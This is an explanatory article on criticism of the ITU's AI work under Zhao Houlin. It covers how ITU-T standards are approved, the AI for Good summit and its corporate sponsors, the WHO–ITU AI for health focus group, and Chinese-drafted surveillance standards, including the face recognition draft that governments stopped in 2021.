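# Criticism of the ITU's AI work under Zhao Houlin

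## What did the ITU do on AI under Zhao Houlin, and what did he control?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for information and communication technology. Zhao Houlin, a Chinese engineer, was its Secretary-General from 2015 to 2022. During his term, the ITU started AI for Good, a summit and later a year-round programme on using artificial intelligence (AI) for development goals. Its members also worked on technical standards for technology that uses AI, including some for video surveillance. Critics objected to both, and some held Zhao responsible. Whether that is fair depends partly on the Secretary-General's powers, which are rather limited over standards.

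Zhao had held senior office at the ITU for sixteen years before he became Secretary-General. The World Economic Forum's short profile, *Zhao Houlin*, lists him as Director of the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau, the secretariat for the ITU's standards work, from 1999 to 2006, and as Deputy Secretary-General from 2007 to 2014. Member states elected him Secretary-General twice, unopposed both times, with 152 of 156 ballots in October 2014 (ITU, 2014) and 176 of 178 in November 2018 (ITU, 2018). The rules allow two four-year terms, so he left at the end of 2022.

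### Who belongs to the ITU, and who votes

The ITU began in 1865 as a telegraph union. It now has 194 member states and around 900 other members, including companies, universities and regional organisations. It has three sectors, which cover radio, development and technical standards. The standards sector is called ITU-T. Every four years the member states meet in a Plenipotentiary Conference, which sets general policy and elects the five top officials. Under Article 9 of the ITU's Constitution, each candidate for those posts stands as a national of the state that proposes them. Zhao was therefore China's candidate, and the Chinese minister of industry and information technology nominated him in 2018.

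A company that pays to take part in the technical work is a Sector member. Article 3 of the Constitution entitles Sector members to participate fully in their sector's activities. They may provide chairs and vice-chairs for its meetings and take part in adopting its standards. They cannot vote, whereas each member state has one vote in study groups (the ITU-T committees where states and companies draft standards) and at the larger conferences. Study groups try to settle nearly everything by consensus, so lacking a vote makes little difference to a company while a text is being drafted, but it does matter at a few formal points near the end.

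### From a company's proposal to a Recommendation

An ITU-T standard is called a "Recommendation". For most of Zhao's time in office, the process for making one followed Resolution 1, the rules of procedure that the sector's assembly of members adopted in 2016 and that ITU (2017) republished. Work begins with a "Question", a description of an area to study. A study group can approve a new Question by consensus if some members, normally at least four, commit to supporting the work, for instance by writing contributions, supplying an editor or hosting meetings. A company with a product or method in that area can then submit a written contribution proposing a standard, or wording for one already under way. Smaller groups inside the study group turn the contributions into a draft. Employees of one company can propose a text, edit it and chair a meeting that discusses it, though other members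 can contest the wording at each stage.

The study group also has to choose between two routes to approval. The alternative approval process (AAP) is for texts without policy or regulatory implications, and is faster than the traditional approval process (TAP), which involves a formal consultation of member states. Under Resolution 1, texts on numbering, addressing, tariffs, charging and accounting go to the TAP by default, and all others go to the AAP. The ITU's list of texts on the TAP in 2025 is consistent with this, as it includes guidelines on the misuse of telephone numbers and on economic and policy aspects of the Internet of Things. States and companies at a meeting can move a text from one route to the other by consensus, and if they cannot agree, the member states vote. A standard for a camera system or a machine-learning function therefore starts on the AAP, and someone at the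 meeting has to make the case that it raises policy questions for it to be moved to the TAP.

The steps of the AAP are in Recommendation A.8, which a regional body of governments reprinted in the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *Proposed Modification to ITU-T Recommendation A.8* (2020). They run as follows:

1. A study group, or a working party within it, gives its "consent". On the ITU's own explanation, this means only that the draft is mature enough to be considered for approval.
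2. The Director of the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau announces a "last call" of four weeks. Any member state or Sector member may object, with reasons and suggested changes.
3. If nobody sends anything beyond typographical corrections, the draft becomes a Recommendation when the four weeks end. There is no meeting and no vote.
4. If substantive comments arrive, the study group's chair consults the bureau and either takes the draft to the next meeting or asks experts to resolve the comments. In the second case a further review of three weeks may follow, and new comments in that review send the draft to a meeting.
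5. The meeting looks for unopposed agreement. If it fails to find it, the draft still passes unless two or more of the member states present oppose it.

A Sector member, such as a company, can force a discussion by commenting in the last call and can prevent unopposed agreement. At the fifth step, however, only opposition from states counts, and one state's opposition is not enough to block a draft. A single state at the meeting can still prevent immediate approval by declaring that the text has policy or regulatory implications, which diverts it to the TAP or back to a new last call. These arrangements outlasted Zhao's term. According to ITU (2024), the edition of A.8 approved in January 2024 left the process itself unchanged.

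Under the TAP, the Director announces the planned approval at least three months before the meeting and asks member states whether the study group may consider it. Companies are notified of the consultation but cannot reply. The study group may proceed if at least 70 per cent of the replies are favourable, or if no member state replies. At the meeting, the delegations must then approve the text without opposition, so a single government can block it. Texts approved by either route have the same status, but the TAP adds a direct question to every government, more time to answer it, and a veto.

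A circular that ITU (2022) sent to members on 1 October 2022, in the last months of Zhao's term, gives an idea of how the AAP runs. Twenty-five drafts had just finished a last call that lasted from 1 to 28 September. Twenty-two went straight to approval, one of them with typographical corrections, and three drew comments that had to be resolved. Two of the approved drafts concerned machine learning in telephone networks. One of the three that drew comments also concerned machine learning, and dealt with service quality in networks for quantum encryption keys. The pattern continued under Zhao's successor. The ITU's *有关采用替换批准程序（AAP）处理的建议书的情况* (2024), a Chinese-language circular of the same kind, lists 32 drafts from one study group that had completed last call, several of them on AI, and all 32 passed. When a draft draws no comments, members may have settled their differences before consent,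 or few of them may have read it.

A Recommendation is voluntary unless a government writes it into law, but governments do take these texts up, and developing nations more often adopt them as policy, as the South China Morning Post reported in *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*. This is probably because a ministry with few engineers cannot easily write its own specification for a city's camera network, and a Recommendation provides a ready-made one from a UN agency. Such a ministry would also struggle to check the drafts. In September 2022 it would have had four weeks to read 25 technical documents, on subjects from cloud computing to quantum cryptography, and any that drew no objection would have been approved.

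### The Secretary-General's part in standards

Zhao did not run this process. Article 17 of the ITU's Constitution places the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau under a Director whom the member states elect separately. Chaesub Lee of the Republic of Korea held that post throughout Zhao's two terms. Both men took office on 1 January 2015, according to the broadcasting union ABU's *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference elects new leadership team* (2015). Member states re-elected Lee in 2018 (second ITU release, 2018), and he signed the circular of October 2022. The Director announces last calls, advises the chairs of study groups, collects governments' replies and manages the money and staff for meetings.

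Under the ITU's Convention, the treaty that supplements its Constitution, study groups adopt draft standards by procedures that the standards sector's assembly sets, so even the Director does not decide what a standard contains. Resolution 1 cites the Convention's provision on this. In the approval steps of both routes, the Secretary-General only publishes the Recommendation after the members have approved it. He has no vote on a draft and cannot amend or veto it. A Secretary-General could not have stopped a face recognition standard by refusing to sign it, or pushed one through over the objections of two states.

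Under Article 11 of the ITU Constitution, the Secretary-General directs the General Secretariat, acts as the ITU's legal representative, coordinates its activities and prepares the information used for its strategic plan. He answers for all administrative and financial matters to the Council, whose 48 member states govern the ITU between Plenipotentiary Conferences. He also chairs the committee of the five elected officials, which does not handle matters that belong exclusively to one sector. These powers affect staff, budgets and what the ITU emphasises in public, so a Secretary-General can use them to favour a subject without changing the text of any standard.

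Zhao did favour AI. In an interview with ITU (2014) just after his first election, he called the ITU a specialised technical agency whose UN status gave its work "a policy dimension". By the time he stood for re-election, he counted AI among its major technical tasks, and in the ITU News Magazine's *Houlin Zhao Candidate for the post of ITU Secretary-General* (2018) he credited the ITU with leadership within the UN system on new technologies such as AI. He is therefore easier to connect with the direction of AI for Good, which needed none of the approvals described above, than with any particular Recommendation.

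Zhao was, however, Director of the standardization bureau in 2000, when the first edition of A.8 appeared, so he knew from the inside how the fast route worked. The ITU's biography, *Houlin Zhao*, credits him with efficiency measures and closer cooperation with industry in those years. It does not mention the AAP, and the members choose the working methods, so this is not evidence that he designed the fast route.

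Article 27 of the Constitution also forbids elected officials and staff to seek or accept instructions from any government or other outside authority, and it obliges member states not to try to influence them. Zhao took an oath to the same effect in November 2006, before starting as Deputy Secretary-General. He read it in Spanish, but the English text in the ITU's *Daily Highlights Nº 9* (2006) commits the official to act "with the interest of the Union only in view". The oath shows what standard applied to Zhao but not how he behaved, and the rule against taking instructions does not settle what counts as favouring one's own country without being instructed to.

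### The ITU's AI work from 2017 to 2022

Most of the AI work took one of three forms: the summit, focus groups and Recommendations. A focus group is a temporary group that explores a new area and passes its results to a study group; it cannot approve a Recommendation itself. The main dates are these:

- 2017: the first AI for Good summit takes place in June, with Zhao among the speakers. Later in the year a study group sets up a focus group on machine learning for 5G mobile networks.
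- 2018: the ITU and the World Health Organization start a joint focus group on AI for health.
- 2019: members approve Recommendation Y.3172, a framework for machine learning in future networks, which came out of the 5G focus group. In December a draft standard on face recognition makes the news.
- 2021: AI for Good runs online sessions through the year. Zhao speaks at three of them, including one on climate science in July and one on health in October.
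- 2022: in September members approve Y.3181, on a "sandbox" for machine learning in future networks, and Y.3182, on using machine learning to manage "slices" of a network across several domains.

Member states separately took up resolutions on AI at their Plenipotentiary Conferences. Much of the standards work on this list is about running telephone networks and attracted little public attention. Critics focused on three other points.

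Critics accused the AI for Good summit of techno-solutionism, or treating social and political problems as if a technical product could solve them, on terms that suited the companies offering such products. Another criticism was that Chinese firms were writing the ITU's surveillance standards. The South China Morning Post, relaying a Financial Times report on leaked documents, named the equipment maker ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom among those proposing standards for face recognition and video monitoring. The third criticism, which concerns Zhao most directly, is that the ITU is too open to state influence to govern AI at all. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative American think tank, wrote that he had "deepened and institutionalized ties between the ITU and Beijing", endorsed China's Belt and Road Initiative and increased the number of Chinese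 employees.

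## Was AI for Good a set of technical fixes on companies' terms?

Critics complained that AI for Good started from a tool and then looked for problems, and this is fairly easy to support because the organisers described the summit in much the same way. The complaint that the summit was run on companies' terms is harder to support for Zhao's years. Companies paid for the summit and spoke at it while he was Secretary-General, but the best evidence that organisers shielded them from criticism comes from 2025, more than two years after he left.

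Critics often complain both that AI for Good favoured technical fixes and that companies set its terms, though either could be true without the other. A conference funded by charities could still propose an app for a district that lacks a clinic, while executives at an industry-dominated conference might discuss why the district has no clinic.

### Projects, speakers and sponsors

The ITU and the XPRIZE Foundation, an American non-profit that runs technology prizes, organised the first AI for Good summit in Geneva on 7–9 June 2017, with twenty UN agencies as partners, according to ITU (2017). The first day was for talks on the state of AI. According to the rough transcript in ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), participants spent the other two days working on guidelines and attending their choice of sessions on subjects such as privacy and ethics, poverty reduction and investment.

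In 2018 the emphasis moved to projects that would serve the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 goals on matters such as poverty, health and climate. Four teams each ran a track and chose projects beforehand that could start at the summit, an approach the programme in ITU (2018) described as "not about reporting, it was about building". This produced 35 proposals, according to IISD's *Global Summit Focuses on the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Advancing SDGs* (2018). By the third summit, 37 UN partner agencies were involved. UN-SPIDER, the UN's programme on satellite data for disasters, gave the goal in its notice *AI for Good Global Summit* (2019) as connecting "AI innovators with problem owners". A problem owner would typically be a UN agency, ministry or charity with a task to get done, and the innovator would be a company or university team with a method that might do it.

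The speakers came from both sides of this exchange. Slides promoting the 2018 summit (ITU, 2018) named Audi, Microsoft, Baidu and Google alongside Harvard, Stanford, Oxford and MIT. For 2019, Qwoted's *AI for Good Global Summit 2019* (2019) listed executives from Microsoft, Mastercard, Siemens and Baidu, but also the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross and Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's AI ethics team. These lists include only prominent names, so they can't be used to estimate what share of the speakers worked for companies.

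The sponsors are better documented. The 2017 and 2018 names below are those Zhao thanked in his opening speeches. The 2019 names are from ITU (2019), and the 2020 names are from a list AIwire (2020) published before that year's summit.

| Year | Sponsors |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Kay Family Foundation, PwC and at least one other |
| 2018 | Saudi Arabia, Kay Family Foundation, PwC, Zero Abuse Project, Sage Foundation |
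| 2019 | Microsoft (platinum sponsor and "strategic partner"); Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), PwC, Kay Family Foundation, Mind AI, Autonomous Driver Alliance; Deloitte, Zero Abuse Project; Live Tiles |
| 2020 | Switzerland, Immersion4, Planet Home; Amazon Web Services; ACM, Kay Family Foundation; Fondation Botnar, Monash Data Futures Institute; Live Tiles, ETRI, Trax.GD |

No large AI developer is listed as a sponsor for the first two years. Microsoft became a top-tier sponsor in 2019, and Amazon's cloud business joined in 2020, one tier below the Swiss government. Two governments, several foundations and a scientific society also paid, so the sponsors did not share a single commercial interest. Microsoft and Amazon, however, sell computing services that the agencies and ministries at the summit might buy.

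### Tools and causes

Most writing on techno-solutionism in this area concerns "AI for good" projects in general. VentureBeat's *No, AI is not for social good* (2019) argued that poverty and the distribution of resources are political problems, often caused by failing institutions, and that technology that doesn't address a problem's root cause diverts attention from it. *The 'AI for Good' Agenda* (Hernández Jurado and Maitra, 2025) described an algorithm deployed in Argentina in partnership with Microsoft. The algorithm's promoters claimed it could predict with 86 per cent accuracy which girls were likely to become pregnant as teenagers. The paper argued that this reduced teenage pregnancy to a matter of identifying individual girls, obscured the role of schooling, sex education and access to contraception, and put the girls under more surveillance.

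In *Nonhuman humanitarianism*, Madianou (2021) came to a similar view from 45 interviews with aid officers, donors, developers and others. She found that the chatbots that aid agencies were testing were not as intelligent as claimed, and that they reduced communication with refugees to its barest form. The UN refugee agency withdrew one in Jordan after a pilot exposed legal and data protection problems. Madianou mentions the Geneva summit only in passing, as a place where projects gather around the Sustainable Development Goals. She objects to that framework because it lets outsiders assume what is good for the people they mean to help.

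None of these cases was a summit project, so they show how such work can go wrong, not that the summit's own projects did. Hernández Jurado and Maitra do, however, object to one part of the summit's format, the Innovation Factory scheme for start-ups, because it looks for products that can grow quickly without changing. They want affected communities to define the problem and consider low-tech answers before anyone proposes AI. The summit's process for matching innovators with problem owners had no obvious place for that step. A ministry that mainly needed more nurses, or a change in the law, would have found few suitable partners in Geneva.

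Some speakers held the attitude that critics describe. In 2017 Marcus Shingles, then XPRIZE's chief executive, asked the audience who was confident that governments or business would achieve the goals. When he saw no hands, he called the group "pretty wise". He put his hopes in individuals with rapidly improving technology because he thought "linear institutions" could not keep pace. He wanted to work around the institutions that critics want to reform.

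But others at the summit did talk about causes. In ITU's rough transcript of the opening, *AI for Good Global Summit Welcome Address* (2018), Mukhisa Kituyi, head of the UN's trade and development body, said that platform companies give services away in exchange for data worth far more. He also asked how poor countries would fill the financing gap if companies concentrated their money on 5G. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, head of the World Health Organization (WHO), told governments to put guardrails in place and not to lose sight of human rights. The organisers therefore allowed political questions to be raised, but these came up mainly in speeches, and that year's working sessions were meant to produce projects. The number of proposals, 35, does not show how many were built or whether they helped.

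### What Zhao said about companies and risk

Zhao was openly on good terms with industry. In his 2017 speech he described a lunch the day before with the chairman of Nokia, where they had agreed on the challenges of AI. He concluded that "the United Nations is a good friend of industry". He called dialogue between UN agencies and companies essential, and promised consultations on how to promote AI innovation. Companies pay to belong to the ITU and help write its standards, so some of this was ordinary courtesy from the agency's head, and it is weak evidence that he favoured any of them. But he did not name any harm for which a company might have to answer.

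Zhao said more about risk in 2018. Intellectual Property Watch (2018) quoted him as saying that AI and big data had "serious implications for privacy and security". He then described what AI could do for disaster response and medical diagnosis. He also spoke of safe and inclusive AI, and of everyone's role in "balancing technological progress with social progress". These remarks were a fair statement of aims, but they set no limit on what companies could do and did not suggest that AI might be the wrong answer to some problems.

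Zhao came closer to the critics' language after leaving office. At a forum on computing power in Barcelona in March 2025, he argued, in China Daily's (2025) paraphrase, that development ethics matter more than technological pathways and that inclusive value outweighs peak computing performance. He called computing power a public good, urged support for smaller companies and developing regions, and warned about waste and energy use. His remedy was to spread computing resources more widely and run them more cleanly. That would answer critics who think AI's benefits go to too few people, but probably not those who doubt that AI should come first. The forum's host was the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation whose initiators include Alibaba and Tencent, so he was not addressing hostile campaigners.

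### Sponsors and the 2025 keynote

According to *AI for social good and the corporate capture of global development* (2024), large technology firms use AI projects for social good to gain legitimacy in development policy and to insert themselves between citizens, who supply data, and the state. Sponsoring a UN summit could serve the same purposes even if nobody at the ITU intended it.

ITU's *AI for Good sponsorship brochure 2023* (2023), from the year after Zhao left, lists what sponsors could buy. The packages included an online session with a keynote or webinar, a recorded interview with a television journalist, a virtual booth, a story on the summit's blog and branding in a newsletter with about 70,000 subscribers. A journalist is unlikely to ask hard questions in an interview that is part of a sponsorship package. In a 2025 circular, Zhao's successor, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, offered sponsorship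 opportunities to any country or organisation that wanted to show off its AI products or ideas.

In July 2025 the organisers asked an invited critic, Abeba Birhane, to change her keynote on AI for social good as "the new face of technosolutionism". Birhane leads an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin. According to Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, she had sent an abstract more than a month ahead and her slides a week ahead, but two hours before the talk the organisers told her to alter it substantially or do an interview without slides. She removed references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes".

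She told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that she also removed a slide on Meta's alleged use of pirated data. She refused to remove a slide that read "No AI for War Crimes" and carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers told her to drop it or add hundreds of other logos so that it would not single those companies out. They first said she would have to withdraw, but changed their minds shortly before she went on stage, and the slide stayed in.

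In a reply published by Coda Story, the ITU said speakers were free to give their own views on what technology does in society, but it did not deny demanding the cuts. Birhane published both versions of her slides, so anyone can check what changed, though hers is the only detailed account of what the organisers said. Not all of the changes protected companies, since an agency of governments has its own reasons to keep Gaza out of a talk. The demand about the logos is much harder to explain that way, and two of the companies concerned, Microsoft and Amazon, had sponsored earlier summits.

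The organisers had invited some critics. Birhane said they had invited her to panels every year, and ITU (2025) also listed Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and another critic of large technology companies. Birhane's keynote, as delivered, still attacked welfare algorithms and firms whose "AI-powered" products relied on human labour, according to Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025). But of the 82 people on the main stage that year, she counted 37 from industry, five from universities and three from civil society organisations.

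Zhao had no part in this. The dispute supports the claim that the summit has become protective of companies, but it would be unfair to apply that claim to 2017 without evidence of something similar from his time.

### The AI for health focus group

The joint focus group of the ITU and the WHO is a useful test of both charges, because it had a definite aim and has finished its work. A study group set it up in July 2018, two months after the summit at which Tedros spoke, and it closed in September 2023. Its aim, according to ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, was a standard framework for assessing AI methods used in diagnosis, triage and treatment. This is quite different from promoting products, and it bears on one of Birhane's own complaints, that AI systems face very few tests before they go on sale, while even a toaster has to pass rigorous ones.

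Anyone could take part for free. Seven working groups wrote general guidance on matters such as ethics and regulation, and 24 topic groups applied it to particular uses, including skin disease and the detection of outbreaks. Companies took part in at least some of these groups. *Online Symptom Checkers* lists Ada, Healthily, Babylon and Buoy Health as participants in the topic group on software that suggests what a patient's symptoms may mean, which all four companies developed. Their staff would know the products' weak points, but the companies also had an interest in a test that their products would pass.

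The group produced 36 documents or other deliverables in five years. *Machine Learning for Health* describes one of them, a quality assessment framework, with example audits of three health tools. The group also worked on open software for running the assessments. Its most visible product was probably the WHO's 2021 guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health. Fraunhofer HHI (2021), a German research institute, reported that the guidance sets out six principles and followed eighteen months of deliberation. At the group's last meeting, in July 2023, members decided which drafts were mature enough to develop further and which to archive, according to ITU (2023).

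There is less evidence of use. HealthAI's *2023 Organizational Strategy* (2023), from an agency that promotes responsible AI in health, cites the group's work and the ethics guidance. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* compares that guidance with four other frameworks and rates its coverage of an AI system's life cycle as partial. Both documents come from people who write guidance themselves. The original aim was for someone to test products with the framework and act on the results, and it is not clear that any regulator or hospital has done so.

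The ITU, the WHO and the UN's intellectual property agency launched a successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health, during the 2023 summit. Its first meeting, in Riyadh, drew nearly 400 participants from 42 countries and decided to restart some of the old groups (ITU, 2023).

This history counts against the idea that AI for Good and the work around it only served to promote companies' products. It counts less strongly against the charge of techno-solutionism. The WHO's guidance discusses ethics at length, but the topic groups took the use of AI in each of their 24 areas as the starting point. Their task did not include considering whether a health ministry would do better to spend the money on staff.

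### Guardrails at the 2026 summit

The ITU now talks about risk much more than Zhao did. The foreword to the ITU's *AI for Good Impact Report* mentions job losses, deepfakes and the use of children's photographs without consent. In *Together for AI for Good*, her keynote at the July 2026 summit, Bogdan-Martin (2026) added AI's rising use of electricity and the gap in adoption between rich and poor countries. She also repeated some people's warning that the next AI system might be the last that humans can control. In an interview presented in partnership with Microsoft, she told GZERO Media (2026) that AI's future depends on the right guardrails.

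The guardrails she described in the keynote were largely skills and technical standards. One priority is a way to verify the identity of AI agents, which are programs that act semi-independently on a user's behalf. Onoe (2026), in *AI for Good 2026*, reported that the ITU was launching a focus group on it. This is probably useful, since a bank needs to know who an agent is acting for when it moves money. But it does not answer the objection about causes, and a technical product is now the proposed solution to problems that AI creates.

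Bogdan-Martin's main example had the same difficulty. An AI system might miss a dangerous pregnancy complication when a woman asks about it in Kiswahili, and a young engineer in Lagos had built a speech system for that language that runs offline on cheap devices. Hernández Jurado and Maitra would presumably welcome an African developer in place of a large American one, but would also want to know whether the women had asked for the system and whether they could reach a midwife.

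Critics of companies' role in AI for Good found more to object to at the 2026 summit. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined Bogdan-Martin to unveil an AI for Good Global Commission. Stokel-Walker reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026) that its members include executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but no civil society or academic voices. More than thirty organisations signed ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), praising the ITU's record of including such groups and asking it to give them a real part in the commission. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, criticised the summit more bluntly. It held a counter-event, *Not AI for Good*, with Birhane among the speakers, and its humanitarian officer, Giulio Coppi, told Stokel-Walker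 that the summit had "spent the week listening to what the industry say 'good' means".

The AI for Good Global Commission has published two descriptions of itself. *About the Commission* lists civil society among the groups whose leaders the commission brings together. The other version, which appears to be later, omits civil society from that sentence and says that new commissioners will join and widen the range of perspectives.

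## Did Chinese companies write the ITU's surveillance standards?

Chinese companies largely wrote the face recognition draft that made news in 2019, but it never became a standard. China Telecom proposed it in 2017, and Chinese companies and research institutes supplied clauses for it. European and other governments then objected, and the study group stopped work on it in April 2021. Several other surveillance standards passed, some with Chinese backing. One of these, on recognising vehicles, shared two editors with the face recognition draft and passed only in late 2025.

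### What the leaked drafts contained

The Financial Times story of 1 December 2019, which named ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, drew on leaked documents that covered face recognition and city and vehicle surveillance. The face recognition draft required a system to store people's facial features in a database. According to the South China Morning Post's summary of the report, these included race, skin colour, face style, birthmarks and scars. The draft suggested that police could use the technology to examine people in public spaces, employers could use it to confirm that staff had turned up for work, and the authorities could find wanted people in hiding by comparing a national "fugitive library" with a "local population library". The Financial Times expected the draft to be finished by the end of 2019 and then go through the AAP, the fast route to approval.

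Cameras and databases from different makers need common formats, as Axios pointed out in *China's move on face-recognition standards*. Axios compared such formats to MP3, a standard that specifies how to encode a file but not what the file may contain. The face recognition draft went further by listing what a database should hold about people and suggesting whom the police might look for. Human rights lawyers complained that this moved from technical specification into policy.

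A database field for race would let the operator of a camera network search for members of an ethnic group as easily as for people with a scar. This was especially alarming because of how China was using the technology. Axios noted that China had sent more than a million Uighurs to re-education camps while developing systems that identify race from facial features. Earlier in 2019, the US government had put Dahua on a trade blacklist for its part in abuses against Muslim minorities.

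Richard Wingfield, head of legal at Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights online, worried about where the standards would be used. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* reports that he told the Financial Times that African states tended to go along with what China and the ITU proposed because they lacked the resources to develop standards themselves. Mehwish Ansari of the digital rights organisation Article 19 said the ITU's standards meetings had "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts present", and she thought it was too early to set any standards in this field.

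### Who wrote the face recognition draft

The leaked text was probably a draft called "Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems", which the ITU abbreviated to F.FRAVSReqs. This is an inference from the title, dates and matching uses, because only ITU members can open the drafts. The legal scholar Jan Wouters connects the newspaper's story with this draft in *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*. He writes that the draft covered police identity checks, fugitives, employee attendance and the tracking of people's movements.

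The ITU's index of documents gives the title, date and sponsor of each paper, so outsiders can at least see who submitted what. China Telecom proposed the subject in September 2017 and attached an initial text, according to the ITU's *New* (2017). The ITU registered the work that November. In June 2018 China Telecom, ZTE, the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences jointly proposed four clauses, listed in the ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2018). China Telecom proposed three more in September 2019, according to the ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2019). The editor posted an updated draft on 14 October, about seven weeks before the story appeared.

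Every sponsor of these papers was Chinese. Dahua was not among them, so it may have worked on one of the other drafts the Financial Times mentioned. But the ITU's rules allow companies to draft standards. Delegates told the newspaper that companies, rather than governments, increasingly wrote ITU standards. Wouters adds that companies have always played a large part in international standards and that Western governments have also worked with their own firms. He thinks China has an advantage because its government and companies are linked closely enough to take a single position.

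### How governments stopped it

The draft belonged to Study Group 16, the multimedia committee that also oversaw the AI for health focus group. Wouters describes objections that governments raised there from spring 2020. The European Commission complained that the draft had no safeguards for personal data or privacy. It argued that nobody could implement the text in the EU, and that it might affect transfers of Europeans' data to countries that implemented it. The Commission therefore wanted the draft to go through the slower TAP.

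The United States, Canada and Australia shared these concerns at an online meeting in April 2020 and questioned whether the ITU had a mandate to adopt norms in this field. Romania later argued that face recognition should have clear ethical limits before anyone standardised it. It pointed out that the UN's own human rights office had expressed serious concerns about the technology, and that the ITU was part of the UN.

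The ITU's entry for the draft, *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017), records a change to the TAP in March 2020 and its confirmation in June. The change seems to have been still unsettled on 8 June, when fourteen European states and the EU asked for it in a paper listed in the ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2020). Canada and the United States also submitted a "proposed way forward" for the same meeting, held from 22 June to 3 July, and the United Kingdom sent proposals and comments. ITU (2020) summarised the meeting's debate on face recognition as "no consensus reached".

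China Telecom tried again in December 2020. Twenty EU member states opposed the draft, as did the Commission, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. A China Telecom employee chaired the meeting and, according to Wouters, seemed to have difficulty accepting that there was no consensus. In April 2021, nineteen European states and the EU formally proposed ending the work, in a paper listed in the ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2021). The study group agreed that month to stop the work.

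The ITU's entry gives no reason for the decision. The most likely reason is that so many governments opposed the draft that it had no realistic chance of approval. The group works by consensus, so the Chinese members presumably accepted the decision in the end.

Moving the draft to the TAP probably did not decide the outcome, because enough states opposed it to block it under the AAP as well. Governments' new attention to the draft probably mattered more. It had been on the ITU's work programme for two years before the leak, and the first government objections that Wouters describes came a few months after it. This timing doesn't prove that the newspaper prompted them, but the text was apparently close to its last call, and without objections it would have passed.

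*Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Regarding Technical Standard-Setting* (2023), by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, presented the face recognition proposal as a leading example of a problematic ITU standard. Its section on the proposal did not mention that the study group had dropped it almost two years earlier.

### The surveillance standards that passed

The street light standard is better evidence that a company shaped a finished text around its own product. Members approved Recommendation Y.4458, on smart street lights, through the AAP on 6 June 2019, six months before the story. The ITU's *Requirements and functional architecture of smart street light service* (2019) lists as supporters China Mobile, ZTE, the equipment maker Fiberhome, China's industry ministry, an organisation called NIIR and Egypt. Its two editors worked for China Mobile and ZTE.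 The ITU's catalogue lists the standard as still in force.

Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019) reported that the standard reflected the design of ZTE's own street light, including an option to add video monitoring to lamp posts. The claim of a close match came from an unnamed source who worked closely with the ITU. The ITU's summary lists the standard's aims as saving energy, more efficient maintenance and better municipal services, and does not mention cameras. The full text is free to download, so the claim is easier to check than claims about the face recognition draft. If the claim is right, ZTE could tell a city that its product already followed a UN agency's standard, while competitors might have to change theirs.

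The ITU was writing surveillance standards well before Zhao became Secretary-General. The first version of F.743, its basic Recommendation on video surveillance, dates from December 2009, and a revised version replaced it in November 2019, according to the ITU's *Requirements and service description for video surveillance* (2019). The ITU's *Requirements for big data-enhanced visual surveillance services* (2019), a related Recommendation numbered F.743.7, came out in May 2019 and covers the use of large collections of video and sensor data to search footage, detect events and predict what will happen next. The ITU's entries for the two Recommendations do not show who drafted them, so they are not evidence of Chinese authorship.

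The dispute over face recognition did not hold up the rest of the surveillance work. The 2020 meeting that failed to agree on face recognition completed three other surveillance texts, including one on cameras whose functions depend on software. In April 2021, as the same experts dropped the face recognition draft, they finished three more texts and started another four, according to ITU (2021). The dropped draft does not appear in the ITU's summary of their work.

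The experts' terms of reference help explain why the work continued. The ITU's *Intelligent visual systems and services* cites a forecast that the market for visual surveillance would grow from about $37 billion in 2018 to $68 billion in 2023, and calls the potential market "huge". It lists sixteen subjects to study, one of which is "security and privacy aspects". The outside partners it names are all standards bodies or industry groups. This mandate gave delegates little basis for asking whether a city should have a visual surveillance system.

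Until 2020, the vehicle recognition draft, known as F.VRVS, had a history much like the face recognition draft's. The ITU's *New* (2018) shows that China Telecom, ZTE and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications proposed it in June 2018. The ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018) names among its editors Doudou Hu and Yuan Zhang, who had both also edited the face recognition draft. In early 2025 the work was still under study, with low priority.

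It has since become Recommendation F.743.36. The study group consented to it under the ITU's Alternative Approval Process (AAP) on 17 October 2025, according to the ITU's approval page, and the published summary (ITU, 2025) appears to date from that December. The standard covers vehicle detection and recognition in surveillance footage, and its stated uses include public security as well as traffic. The summary mentions data security requirements but not privacy.

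Police can learn a lot about a person by tracking their car, so the objections to the face recognition draft would partly apply here too. EU law gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people, which may be why European governments fought harder over faces. The campaign of 2020 and 2021 stopped one text, but the ITU continued to standardise surveillance technology. On 14 December 2025, members also approved a standard on training the algorithms used in intelligent video surveillance, according to the ITU's *Protocols of algorithm-training systems for intelligent video surveillance* (2025).

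### Do developing countries adopt these standards as policy?

Much of the alarm in 2019 rested on the claim that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly turn ITU standards into policy. The South China Morning Post and Biometric Update both took this claim from the Financial Times, which Wouters also cites for it, so their agreement adds little support. None of them names a country that wrote an ITU surveillance standard into a law, regulation or public contract.

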